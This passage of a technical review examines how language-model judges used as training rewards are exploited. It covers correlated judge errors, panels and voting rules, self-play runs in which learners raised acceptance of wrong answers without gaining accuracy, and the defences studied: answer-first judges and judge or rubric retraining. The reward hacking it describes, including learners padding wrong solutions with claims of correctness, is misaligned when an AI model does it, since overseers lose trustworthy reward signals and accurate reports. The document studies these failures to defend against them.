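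In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and were scored against the majority label from 100 people. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% accuracy, but the real panel reached 72.0%. That was better than its average member (67.5%) and about the same as its best one (71.8%). All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

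The loss of information follows from the variance of an average. If $n$ judges have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, their average error has variance $\sigma^2(1+(n-1)\rho)/n$. Independent judges would achieve the same variance with a panel of size

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of $\rho = 0.39$, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above $1/\rho$, or about 2.6.

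*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared panels on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark that records which response in each pair is better. The frontier judges in the table are leading commercial models, and the open judges are much smaller.

| Panel | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Average member's accuracy | Majority accuracy |
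|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 open judges | 0.20 | 2.8 | 66% | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 0.56 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% |
| 6 frontier judges | 0.44 | 1.9 | 89% | 90.0% |
| 6 frontier and 5 open judges | 0.19 | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% |

The frontier judges made fewer mistakes but shared more of them. GPT, Claude and Grok come from three different companies, yet they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding the five open judges to the six frontier ones made the panel equivalent to twice as many independent judges and raised its accuracy slightly, although the three-judge panel was more accurate. On a second dataset, about safety preferences, the mixed panel was the most accurate.

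Panels often help when the answers are fixed. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) cites earlier studies in which juries of three or more models beat single judges, including a medical study whose jury exceeded the level of agreement between clinicians. Repeated votes from a single model add less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), going from one vote to five raised the accuracy of a Qwen3-1.7B judge from 46.3% to 48.2%.

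### Judges related to the learner

The judges also need to make different mistakes from the learner, because a judge tends to accept a wrong answer it would have given itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges therefore overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own provider or family.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and compared the accuracy of the answers a judge accepted with the accuracy of all the answers it saw. The difference was largest when the judge and the model that wrote the answers came from different families, and smallest when a model judged itself. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.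 Using a stronger judge from the learner's own family may therefore do little to reduce the errors they share.

Training data can create the same relationship. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that a judge favours models trained on text from the judge itself, its parent, its descendant or another model in its family. A developer who fine-tunes a learner on a strong model's answers and then uses that model as the judge has this problem before reinforcement learning starts.

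Using judges from different providers does not guarantee that their errors are independent. In Hossain and colleagues' data, frontier judges from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language model judges and commercial judges called decision models, which are a different class of judge. It lists several possible causes, including shared training priors and overly literal reading of the rubric, but its data could not show which were responsible.

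### A self-play experiment with an outside check

All these measurements used fixed sets of answers. A self-play experiment from July 2026, described in a single-author preprint, tracked the errors through training. Qwen3 models answered school-level arithmetic problems from GSM8K and also judged the answers without seeing the answer key. A program checked each final answer against the key, but neither the learner nor the judge saw the result.

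The learner's longer reasoning mode was turned off, and it could return only a final answer and a short trace. This kept Qwen3-4B's accuracy at about 21%, although the same model solved 93% of the problems when it worked them out as a judge. In each round of training, the learner wrote four answers to each of 128 questions. It was then trained with DPO on pairs of answers, one that the judge accepted and one that it rejected.

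Across three runs, the judge's acceptance rate on the 1,319 test questions rose from 71.6% to 93.8%. True accuracy stayed near 20%, so almost all of the increase came from accepting wrong answers.

The judge–truth gap can be written in terms of the judge's two kinds of error. Let $A$ be the learner's accuracy, $F$ the false-positive rate and $N$ the false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The judge accepts $A(1-N)$ of all answers because they are right and $(1-A)F$ although they are wrong. Subtracting $A$ from the total gives

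$$G = (1-A)F - AN$$

Before training, accuracy $A$ was 0.209, $F$ was 0.651, and the judge accepted about 96.4% of correct answers, so $N$ was 0.036. The formula gives $0.515 - 0.008 = 0.507$, which matches the measured difference between the acceptance rate of 0.716 and accuracy.

The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything. Then $F$ is 1 and $N$ is 0, so the gap is $1-A$. For a learner that is right 20% of the time, the gap can be at most 80 points. After training, it was about 74 points. For a learner that is right 95% of the time, the gap can't exceed 5 points however bad the judge is, and the settings with high accuracy did show small gaps. A small gap does not prove that the judge is good, though. If half the answers are right and the judge misjudges 30% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, the two errors cancel and the gap is zero.

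The experiment repeated the training with four sizes of Qwen3, again with three runs each. The table shows results on 128 of the test questions, which were slightly easier than the full set.

| Model | Accuracy before → after | False positives before | Accepted after | Gap after | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 18% → 16% | 67% | 79% | 64 points | 84 points |
| 4B | 31% → 30% | 65% | 91% | 61 points | 70 points |
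| 8B | 32% → 33% | 44% | 95% | 62 points | 67 points |
| 14B | 42% → 39% | 61% | 92% | 53 points | 61 points |

The 8B judge accepted the fewest wrong answers at the start, but after training its gap came closest to the maximum. In Wang's results, by contrast, a larger judge from the same family was fooled less. Wang enlarged only the judge, whereas here the learner grew too. A larger judge may therefore offer less protection when the learner is equally capable.

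When Gemma-3-12B took both roles, the acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points in three of five runs, with no detectable change in accuracy. It did not rise in the other two.

### Testing the answers on other judges

The learner does not seem to have exploited a quirk of its own judge, because other models also accepted its wrong answers. In one of the three runs with Qwen3-4B, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama-3.1-8B judge and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma-3-12B judge, neither of which had any part in the training. A Qwen3-14B judge still accepted 77% of the wrong answers that had fooled Qwen3-4B. Liu and colleagues' learners also fooled GPT-4.1 after training against Qwen3 judges.

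The Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges then formed a panel that accepted an answer only if all three did. In the same run, the panel accepted 55% of wrong answers, barely fewer than the Llama judge alone. This was the panel's lowest rate in the three runs, and its average was 65%.

Independent judges with the same individual rates would still have accepted 47%. Most of the panel's failure therefore came from each judge becoming easier to fool. Their tendency to accept the same answers added only about eight percentage points. A developer who measured only the correlation between judges could miss this. In that run, all three judges accepted 255 answers that they had not unanimously accepted before training, and 117 of those had previously fooled none of them.

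Using the panel as the training reward did not solve the problem either. Over three runs, the share of the learner's wrong answers that the unanimous panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%, and accuracy did not change. Training a Qwen learner against a single judge from another family, Llama, left a gap of about 40 points.

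### Why a different voting rule would not help

The preprint explains these results with a model in which all the judges respond to one shared signal, the plausibility $s$ of the answer. Judge $i$ accepts a wrong answer with probability $q_i(s)$, which never falls as $s$ rises. For a given $s$, the judges decide independently.

Now take any rule for combining the verdicts in which one more acceptance never turns a pass into a fail, and a unanimous yes always passes. Majority voting, averaging and unanimity all qualify. The panel passes the answer at least as often as all the judges accept it:

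$$\Pr(\text{pass}\mid s)\ \geq\ \prod_i q_i(s)$$

If more plausible wrong answers push every $q_i$ toward 1, the product also approaches 1, so a learner that can keep making its wrong answers more plausible will eventually get past any such panel.

Suppose three judges each accept 90% of plausible wrong answers and 10% of implausible ones, and the learner starts with equal numbers of each. Each judge accepts 50% of wrong answers, so if their errors were independent, all three would accept the same wrong answer 12.5% of the time. The actual rate is 36.5%, because the judges tend to be fooled by the same answers. If training makes every wrong answer plausible, the rate rises to 73%. Requiring nine such judges to agree would lower it to 39%, so adding judges helps until the learner finds even more plausible answers.

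The argument depends on every judge following the same signal. If a fourth judge accepted 5% of wrong answers regardless of how plausible they were, the unanimous panel would accept less than 4%, even after training. Programs written by Qwen3-1.7B give some idea of how far real judges are from being independent before any training. Three judges accepted 26%, 45% and 60% of its wrong programs. They unanimously accepted 16%, which is more than twice the rate expected if they were independent, but still lower than the strictest judge's 26%.

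Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge scores a response one point too high, the scores are the same as accurate judges would give a response that is one point better. Disagreement among judges shows only the errors that differ between them, which averaging already reduces.

### Where panels did reduce the damage

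Afrin and Shihab also found that panels helped. A small model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems from GSM8K, and each panel selected the answer it scored highest. A panel of five selected correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and its scores overstated the quality of the selected answers by less. More elaborate ways of weighting the judges did not detectably improve on a plain average. There was plenty of room to improve, since the panel picked a correct answer on 10% of problems and one was available on about 37%.

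Picking from 32 answers gives much less opportunity to exploit a panel's errors than training does. Afrin and Shihab bound the quality lost by trusting the panel by $2\sqrt{2v\ln K}$, where $K$ is the number of answers and $v$ describes the spread of the panel's average error. Adding judges lowers $v$, but not below the part that comes from errors they share. With $v$ fixed, the bound grows slowly with $K$, and it may not hold once training changes the kind of answer the learner writes.

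In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with and without a panel of judges. The reward was based on the probability a judge assigned to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. When the model judged its own answers using its current weights, its accuracy on GSM8K rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed while its reward kept rising. Its wrong solutions had become full of claims that the answer was correct. Adding three frozen models as judges and averaging the four scores made the reward rise more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training.

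The self-play learner made no such early gain. The experiment suppressed its reasoning, whereas Rentschler and Roberts let their learner write out its solutions. Even training the self-play learner on the true answers did not raise its accuracy, so the flat accuracy can't be attributed to the judge, although the increase in accepted wrong answers can be.

Rentschler and Roberts found that giving the judge a few correct answers helped more than adding judges. When they gave it the true answer for 10% of the training prompts, accuracy remained stable, and at 1% it declined only slightly. On the prompts where the judge had the true answer, a persuasive wrong solution no longer earned a high score.

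The judges on a panel can also share a tendency to reject correct answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two learners to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. Yue and Vance made the judges strict to teach the learners to abstain, but these judges doubted correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Belgrade for Yugoslavia.

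The training set contained only twelve correct answers of this kind. A majority vote of five judges, set to accept 35% of the untrained learner's answers, rejected ten or eleven of the twelve. After training, on questions that were not in the training set, one learner refused to give 85% of the former capitals it had known, and the other refused to give 95%. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three other judges also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time, so the vote could correct few of these errors.

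False acceptances followed a different pattern in the same experiments. A judge accepted its own learner's wrong answers more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on training questions but only 3 points on new ones. These errors were mostly specific to the learner's own judge, so a panel would probably have caught many of them. The learners could write only a few words, which left no room for a persuasive explanation, and a fairly strong KL penalty kept them close to the original model. Panels may therefore work better when the learner has little room to argue.

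### Answering before using the learner's answer

The self-play experiment also tested a judge that had to write its own answer first. It could still see the learner's response, but accepted it only if the two final answers matched. On a sample of 128 questions, this reduced the Qwen3-4B judge's false-positive rate from 71.9% to 1.2%, or about one wrong answer accepted. The judge's own answer was correct 97% of the time.

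The 71.9% came from a judge instructed to recompute the answer and reject the response if unsure. A judge therefore had to produce its own answer, and its verdict had to depend on that answer, because asking it to check was not enough. The change also worked for a Llama-3.1-8B judge, whose false-positive rate averaged 3.5% over three runs.

A stricter version hides the learner's response until the judge has finished its own answer. On the full test set, this judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers before self-play and 1.0% afterwards, along with 97% of correct ones. When it supplied the training reward, it accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers across three runs, while the ordinary judge went from accepting 65% of wrong answers to 89% on the same questions. The method kept the judge's scores from inflating, but the learner's accuracy stayed about the same, so the experiment does not show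 that the method helps a learner improve.

Answering first helps when the response is hidden because the judge then accepts a wrong answer only if it reaches the same wrong answer itself. The share of all answers that are wrong but accepted therefore cannot exceed the judge's error rate. For a judge that solves 93% of problems, that share is at most 7%. It is usually smaller, because two models that both get a problem wrong often give different answers. If the judge sees the response first, it may copy the mistake, and the limit no longer applies.

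Having the judge answer first also makes the feedback more stable. A frozen judge that has not seen the response gives the same distribution of answers to a question throughout training, whatever the learner writes in its explanation, so it works like an answer key with some mistakes in it.

The false-positive rate can still rise, because it is the share of the learner's wrong answers that the judge accepts. Suppose the judge gets 7% of questions wrong and the learner gets 10% wrong. If the learner gives the judge's wrong answer on all of that 7%, the judge accepts 70% of the learner's wrong answers. Training encourages this overlap, since matching the judge's mistake earns full reward. The overlap is also more likely from the start if the judge is related to the learner.

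### Which tasks can use an answer-first judge?

Answering first helps only if the judge can solve the task. In a test without training, Qwen3 judges chose among 16 programs written for each of 120 coding problems, and unit tests showed which programs worked. Answering first reduced the 8B judge's gap on the selected programs from 38 points to 23. For the 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 points to 64. A 14B judge did no better than the 8B judge. Developers often want a judge for problems that are hard for current models, where the judge's own error rate is highest.

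Some of the benefit of answering first may come from extra computation. In the replication with Gemma, the ordinary judge could write up to 256 tokens, while the answer-first judge, a Qwen3-4B model with its reasoning mode on, could write up to 2,048. The acceptance rate did not become inflated in any of the three runs with the answer-first judge. But in one of those three, the rate had not risen with the ordinary judge either, so only two runs tested whether answering first prevents the inflation.

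Yue and Vance's results extend the idea to factual questions. Before training, they sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained learner. If at least 20 agreed, that answer became the key, and otherwise only "I don't know" earned a reward. Like the answer-first judge, this grader settles on its answer before it sees the response. Averaged over six pairings of learner and dataset, learners trained this way scored within 0.2 points out of 100 of those trained on the real answer key. They refused to answer 9% and 11% of the questions about former capitals they had known, far fewer than when the panel graded them.

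The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on trivia questions, where the score was 3.4 points lower because the learner was often confidently wrong. Raising the required agreement to 27 fixed this, but choosing that number required some labelled questions. These votes never changed, unlike the majority votes that collapsed when the learner kept voting on its own current answers.

Both methods need answers that a program can match, which rules out essays and most advice. A judge could write its own essay first, but it would then have to decide whether a different essay was as good, and a persuasive learner could influence that decision. The self-play preprint leaves open-ended tasks to future work but suggests that a judge could commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead. A rubric narrows what the judge can be persuaded of, but the judge still has to decide whether the response meets each criterion.

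## Does retraining the judge on the learner's new outputs restore stability?

Retraining the judge on the learner's latest answers can stop the learner from exploiting the judge's errors, but only if those answers are labeled by a reliable source, such as human raters or rule-based checks. Several recent methods instead take the labels from the learner and the judge. These methods have raised benchmark scores in fairly short runs, but they offer little protection against an error that both models share.

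### What retraining repairs and what it moves

Retraining the judge on the learner's new answers can restore the accuracy that a frozen judge loses as the learner changes. But retraining also changes how the judge scores answers, so the learner is no longer training against a fixed objective.

Adding a second trick to the constructed example about frozen judges shows what successful retraining depends on. The learner again starts with 40% correct answers and 1% that use trick A, a kind of wrong answer that the judge scores above correct ones. Another 1% use trick B, which the judge already recognises and scores at 0.2, like the ordinary wrong answers that make up the rest. As before, with a KL weight $\beta$ of 0.05, the best policy uses trick A in 58% of its answers and is correct in the other 42%.

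The developer now collects answers from this learner, retrains the judge on them, and trains the learner again from its original weights. There are at least three possible outcomes:

- The labels are right, and the new judge still recognises trick B. Both tricks score 0.2, and accuracy rises to nearly 100%.
- The labels are right, but the new judge no longer recognises trick B, because the new data contain almost no examples of it. The learner switches to trick B, and accuracy stays at 42%.
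- The old judge supplies the labels. The new judge learns to prefer trick A as well, and nothing improves.

The timing of retraining also matters. With $\beta = 0.2$, the learner would have stopped at 88% accuracy, with trick A in 6% of its answers. A developer who retrained the judge at that stage would find about 60 examples of the trick among 1,000 answers, before the trick had done much harm.

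### Fresh labels from outside the loop

In iterated RLHF, developers collect new human preferences on the learner's latest answers, retrain the reward model, and optimise the learner again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tests this procedure on a small scale, with a 410M-parameter learner and reward models of 70M or 160M parameters. A 7B reward model stood in for human labellers. In each of four rounds, it compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the learner then trained for 6,000 steps. The 7B model never changed, so it judged answers by the same standard in every round.

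Retraining clearly helped. In the first round, learners that moved far from their starting point (a KL divergence above about 200) ended with negative scores from the 7B model. By the fourth round, scores at that distance stayed positive, however the researchers combined data from different rounds. The gap between the small reward model's scores and the 7B model's also narrowed, but the gains flattened after three rounds and some over-optimisation remained.

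The researchers tested training the reward model on only the newest comparisons, on a sample of the same size from all rounds, and on every comparison so far. Using every comparison worked best, but by the fourth round that set held 4,000 comparisons and the other two held 1,000, so it had more comparisons as well as older ones. The sample from all rounds, which also included older comparisons, did only slightly better than the newest data. In this experiment, having more labels seems to have mattered more than having old ones.

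Developers can also combine the reward models themselves. With 70M-parameter reward models, averaging the scores of all the models trained so far was no better than using the latest one. With 160M-parameter models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked almost as well as pooling the data by the fourth round.

A better reward model did not restore a learner that had already over-optimised. The best runs restarted the learner from its original weights in every round. Learners that continued from the previous round's weights over-optimised again in the second round, and their average score from the 7B model never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Learners that restarted improved every round, with reward models trained on data sampled in the same way. The paper attributes the failure to lost randomness, because reinforcement learning has little to choose between when a learner's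 answers hardly vary. Starting each round from a blend of old and new weights helped on average but did not rescue the worst runs.

In every round, the repair also lasted only until the learner moved beyond the answers in the latest training data, when disagreement between the two reward models grew again. The researchers compared the full spread of the models' scores, because averages can hide disagreement about the highest-scoring answers.

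The convergence theorem does not cover this loop because the learner may react too sharply, and the experiment's KL weight was only 0.0001. In the earlier two-response example, learning with that weight is guaranteed to settle only if the judge's sensitivity is below 0.0004. However, that example assumes a fully optimised learner, and a learner that stops after 6,000 steps reacts less. The flattening after three rounds could mean that the loop was approaching a stable point, or only that each round was adding less.

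A stable point would be more valuable here than in self-judging, where a model that always gives the same wrong answer can also be stable. Because the labels come from outside, a stable reward model would be as accurate on its learner's answers as its size and training allow.

### A rule that misses many correct answers

In mathematics, a program can label answers more cheaply than people can, but it may reject some correct ones. In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested a checker called Math-Verify on about 1,100 solutions. Of the solutions it accepted, 96% were correct, but it accepted only 63% of the correct solutions because it often could not read answers in unusual formats.

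A trained reward model handles unusual formats better than the checker, but a learner can exploit it. Hong and colleagues therefore use the checker to keep correcting a 1.5B reward model during training. At every step, the reward model scores the learner's answers, and GRPO updates the learner. The method then selects one answer per question that the checker accepts. These answers are reliable examples of correct work because the checker is rarely wrong when it accepts an answer. An assistant model rewrites each one to end in a wrong result, repeating until the checker rejects the rewrite. The reward model then learns to score the original above the rewrite.

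The table gives accuracy on the MATH500 test set for two learners.

| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.63% | 29.58% |
| Checker only | 57.55% | 34.20% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.70% | 20.70% |
| Reward model updated every step | 58.05% | 34.88% |

With the frozen reward model, the Qwen learner's accuracy fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while its reward jumped to nearly 1. The much lower accuracy in the table probably comes from later in the run. With the updated reward model, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy did not collapse.

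The frozen reward model failed even though its input included the reference answer. Access to the right answer helped in Rentschler and Roberts' experiment, but it is not enough if the scores still depend on how the learner writes.

The reason the updates worked is less obvious. The wrong examples were rewrites of correct answers, so the reward model did not train on the answers it had wrongly scored highly. The updates may have worked because the two answers in each pair shared most of their text, which would have made them hard to separate by length or tone and forced the reward model to rely on whether the result matched the reference.

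Using the checker alone gave nearly the same accuracy, so a developer with a good checker may not need the reward model. The experiment is more useful as evidence that incomplete labels can keep a judge from being exploited. Hong and colleagues report that the reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark stayed near 89.7% throughout. That rules out a general decline in the reward model, but the learner's accuracy is better evidence that the exploitation stopped.

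With Kimi K2, a large open-weight model released in 2025, Moonshot AI extended the idea to tasks that no program can check. According to the technical report, the model acts as its own critic on these tasks, comparing pairs of responses against rubrics. During reinforcement learning, the developers kept updating the critic with the model's responses to checkable tasks. The outside information therefore comes from subjects such as mathematics, and the method relies on that information also improving judgments of writing. K2's release shows that developers can use such a critic at scale, but not how much the updates contributed.

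### Treating the newer answer as the better one

If training improves the learner, its newer answers should usually be better than its older ones. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) use this assumption instead of outside labels. They train the learner with DPO on the reward model's preferences, then have the old and new versions of the learner answer the same prompts. They label each new answer as the better one and retrain the reward model on these pairs.

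The assumption is safest early in training. For the learner with two tricks in the constructed example, mild optimisation ($\beta = 0.5$) raises accuracy from 40% to 67%. If the old and new learners each answer a question independently, the new answer is right and the old one wrong in 40% of pairs, and the reverse holds in 13%. About three quarters of the labels are therefore correct among pairs where only one answer is right. After strong optimisation ($\beta = 0.05$), the figures are 25% and 23%, so the labels are hardly better than chance. Nearly all the wrong labels now rank trick A above a correct answer, so retraining strengthens the error that the learner exploited.

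Shi and colleagues use two safeguards. They discard a pair if the current reward model scores the new answer lower than the old one by more than a standard deviation. They also save several versions of the learner and keep the one whose answers most often beat the previous learner's, stopping altogether if its answers win less than 60% of the time. But both checks use the current reward model's scores, so Trick A passes them because it scores highly.

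Over the two reported rounds, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 23.1% to 54.1%, compared with 47.2% after three rounds of DPO with a frozen reward model. On RewardBench, which has its own labels, the reward model's accuracy rose from 84.7% to 87.0%. Almost all of this gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 86.4% to 95.7%.

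The retrained reward model was also better for training a different learner. Mistral-7B reached a win rate of 46.8% with it and 42.0% with the original. This suggests that the reward model had learned something general about good answers as well as patterns specific to one learner's outputs.

In a further pass through the data, Shi and colleagues restarted both models from their original weights and used the previous models only to generate training data. Both improved again, but they warn that the method may over-optimise if the rounds continue indefinitely, as we would expect from the example.

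### Rewriting the criteria

Developers can also leave the judge's weights alone and change its rubric. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), one Qwen3-8B model answers the prompts and writes the rubrics, which a frozen Qwen3-1.7B judge applies. The 8B model uses the same weights for both tasks, so training it on either one also changes how it does the other.

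The RACE method mainly addresses the loss of signal when a rubric becomes too easy for the learner and, in many groups of answers, every answer gets the same score. Chen and colleagues examined this in a run of EvoLM, an earlier method that switches between training the learner and training the rubric writer on a fixed schedule. The share of groups with identical scores was between 27% and 32% up to step 800, but rose to 44% by step 1,000.

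When a group's scores are close, RACE first checks why. If the answers themselves are nearly the same, it leaves the group out of the update. If the answers differ but the rubric fails to separate them, RACE stores the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in a pool. When many groups have high and nearly equal scores, it pauses the learner's training and trains the rubric writer on the stored pairs. It resumes training the learner once the rubrics stop improving.

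Let $m_{\text{old}}$ be the difference between the two answers' scores under the old rubric, and $m_{\text{new}}$ the difference under the new one. The rubric writer's reward is

$$\frac{m_{\text{new}}}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\ 0.05)}$$

limited to the range from −1 to 1. If the old difference was 0.01, a new rubric earns 0.6 for a difference of 0.03, and full reward for 0.05 or more. A rubric that puts the two answers in the opposite order earns a negative reward.

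This reward assumes that the old rubric ranked the answers correctly, so the method can widen the gaps between scores without making the scores more accurate. If the old rubric ranked a persuasive wrong answer slightly above a correct one, a new rubric would get a higher reward for widening that gap. When all the scores in a group are equal, a fixed tie-breaking rule chooses the pair, so the order contains no information about quality.

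The learner improved on tests with answer keys. After 500 updates, its average across eight benchmarks was 73.0%, compared with 71.3% for EvoLM and 70.1% for a learner trained on fixed rubrics from Qwen3-8B. The small judge also chose the better answer more often with RACE's rubrics, averaging 49.2% on RewardBench 2, compared with 46.0% with EvoLM's. About a quarter of the groups still had identical scores, but that share did not keep rising.

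Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) go further in *EvoRS* and revise the whole scoring procedure, which can include overall grades, checklists, penalties and comparisons, along with rules for combining them. If the learner has started to invent statistics, adding a criterion about evidence may hardly affect a judge that gives one overall grade, whereas a separate penalty for unsupported figures lowers the score directly.

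Every five training steps, a designer model reads recent answers and their scores, looks for a fault, and may propose several revisions to the scoring procedure. The system scores the same answers under the current procedure and each revision. It adopts a revision only if the change corrects the fault without disturbing scores that were already useful. The procedure stays fixed between revisions, so the learner trains on a series of short stationary periods.

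Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on writing and roleplay, with Qwen3.5-27B as the judge. Three other language models graded the final learners, and the table gives the average of the three scores.

| Scoring procedure during training | Writing | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.9 | 60.9 |
| Fixed rubric | 56.3 | 59.9 |
| Only the criteria change | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| Final *EvoRS* procedure, fixed from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |
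| Whole procedure changes | 57.0 | 65.7 |

The fourth row is the most informative. On roleplay, using the revised procedure from the start did much worse than revising it during training. This suggests that the best procedure depends on the learner's current ability, since a procedure that was simply better should have worked at least as well from the start. For example, a strict checklist may separate a trained learner's answers but give every early answer a zero. On writing, the differences are small enough that they could have other causes.

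Hacking may also have misled the language models that graded these results. Li and colleagues partly address this with an audit that checks answers for known hacking patterns, using a list they hid from the designer. On writing tasks, the patterns appeared in 7.7% of answers before training, 13.8% after training with the fixed rubric, and 6.5% after training with *EvoRS*. The audit could not detect kinds of hacking missing from the list.

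### Keeping old failures in the training data

A judge that trains only on the newest answers may lose its ability to recognise older mistakes, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In the constructed example, the judge could no longer recognise trick B because the learner had stopped using it, so the learner could then return to the trick.

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. A learner sometimes invents facts and sometimes refuses to answer. After an update, it mostly refuses, so the judge's new examples of bad answers are nearly all refusals. Training on these examples does little to keep the judge penalising invented facts, although the learner could start producing them again.

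In their method, the learner imitates a stronger model, the teacher, from its written answers alone. The judge trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and learns to score the teacher's above the learner's. GRPO then uses these scores to train the learner, and both models update at every step. Ma and colleagues prove that the ideal judge's score is

$$r^\star(x,y) = \ln\frac{\tau(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

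where $\tau$ is the teacher's probability of the response, $q$ is its probability among the bad examples, and $c$ is the same for every response to the prompt. The score depends directly on which of the learner's answers the judge has trained on.

In this case, the judge has to change as the learner does. Suppose the teacher gives response A 80% of the time and response B 20% of the time, while the learner does the opposite. The ideal judge scores A above B by $\ln 16$, or about 2.77. If the judge were then frozen, A would always score higher, and with no KL penalty the learner would end up giving A every time. If the judge keeps retraining, the gap narrows as the learner gives A more often and reaches zero when the learner matches the teacher.

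A judge that reacts quickly can also make the learner overshoot. Ma and colleagues therefore draw half of each of the judge's training batches from a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons. Only the judge trains on these old answers, since GRPO still trains the learner on new ones. In the example, if earlier versions of the learner gave A and B equally often, mixing in their answers reduces the initial gap from 2.77 to about 2.01.

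The pool also reduces the judge's sensitivity once the learner has matched the teacher. If the learner's probability of A then rises from 0.80 to 0.81, an ideal judge trained only on new answers moves the gap by 0.064 in favour of B. If half of its examples come from a pool where A still makes up 80%, the gap moves by only half as much at first, 0.032, and the rest of the change follows as new answers replace the old ones. GRPO's rescaling would cancel this effect if there were only two kinds of response, but with more, the pool can change the relative spacing of their scores.

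Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B learners on answers from GPT-5 Chat, with three runs of each method. Three other language models compared the learners' answers with reference answers, on a scale where 50 meant equal quality. Adding the pool raised the average score by 1.0 to 2.0 points. In one run, they tracked how often the judge scored the teacher's answer above the learner's newest one. With the pool, that rate fell below chance once in 748 updates, compared with six times without it.

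The pool covers only about the last 16 steps, so it can smooth out quick reversals but would not preserve the judge's ability to recognise a mistake that disappeared a hundred steps earlier. The label on each pair also shows only which answer the teacher, GPT-5 Chat, wrote, so the judge learns to reward resemblance to that model, including its mistakes.

Shi and colleagues found a related benefit from older data. When they trained their reward model only on comparisons between old and new learners, its benchmark accuracy fell slightly. When they used only preferences from the original reward model, the learner's win rates fell by 6.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.5 on Arena-Hard. Mixing the two worked best. They suggest that the original preferences prevented forgetting, while the new comparisons adapted the reward model to the changing learner.

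### When the two parts fit only each other

Training two components together can make each depend on details of the other. *Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that train alongside a skill bank, which holds written instructions that the agent consults during a task. New instructions come from the agent's experience, and the training method tends to keep those that help the current agent.

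They prove that if the method always keeps the best available bank for its agent, and the available banks include every rewrite considered, then none of those rewrites can improve the agent's results. This follows almost directly from the assumptions. The proof does not show how much worse the rewrites will be, so they measured this for four training methods in six settings by rewording the instructions, removing necessary steps or adding irrelevant ones, and replacing correct strategies with wrong ones.

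Under the most damaging change, success rates fell by 5 to 13 points, erasing 52% to 93% of the skill bank's gain. Wrong instructions would hurt any agent that follows them, so rewording is a more revealing test. In one setting, rewording that kept the meaning lowered the success rate by 10.9 points from a peak of 50.3%. In five of the six settings, agents became more sensitive to at least one kind of change as training went on.

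Feng and colleagues studied skill banks, not judges. The closest parallel would be a learner that scores well with the judge it trained alongside but less well with an equally good judge that words its criteria differently. How much this matters probably depends on why developers keep a change to the judge. If they keep changes that raise the learner's score, they are selecting a judge that suits this learner. *EvoRS* instead keeps changes that correct a fault in the scoring. Similarly, in Feng and colleagues' theory, selecting skill banks that challenge the agent makes it less fragile.

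### Update speed, memory and outside labels

The six training methods differ in how often the scoring changes, which older data they keep, and what decides that one answer is better than another.

| Method | When the scoring changes | Older data | What decides which answer is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated RLHF | After each round of 6,000 steps | All earlier comparisons, in the best version | A fixed 7B model in place of people |
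| Hong and colleagues | Every step | None | A rule-based checker |
| Shi and colleagues | Between rounds | Preferences from the original reward model | The newer learner's answer wins |
| Chen and colleagues | After about 20 to 30 learner steps | A pool of pairs the rubric failed to separate | The old rubric's scores |
| Li and colleagues | Every five steps at most | A record of past revisions | A designer model and a test on recent answers |
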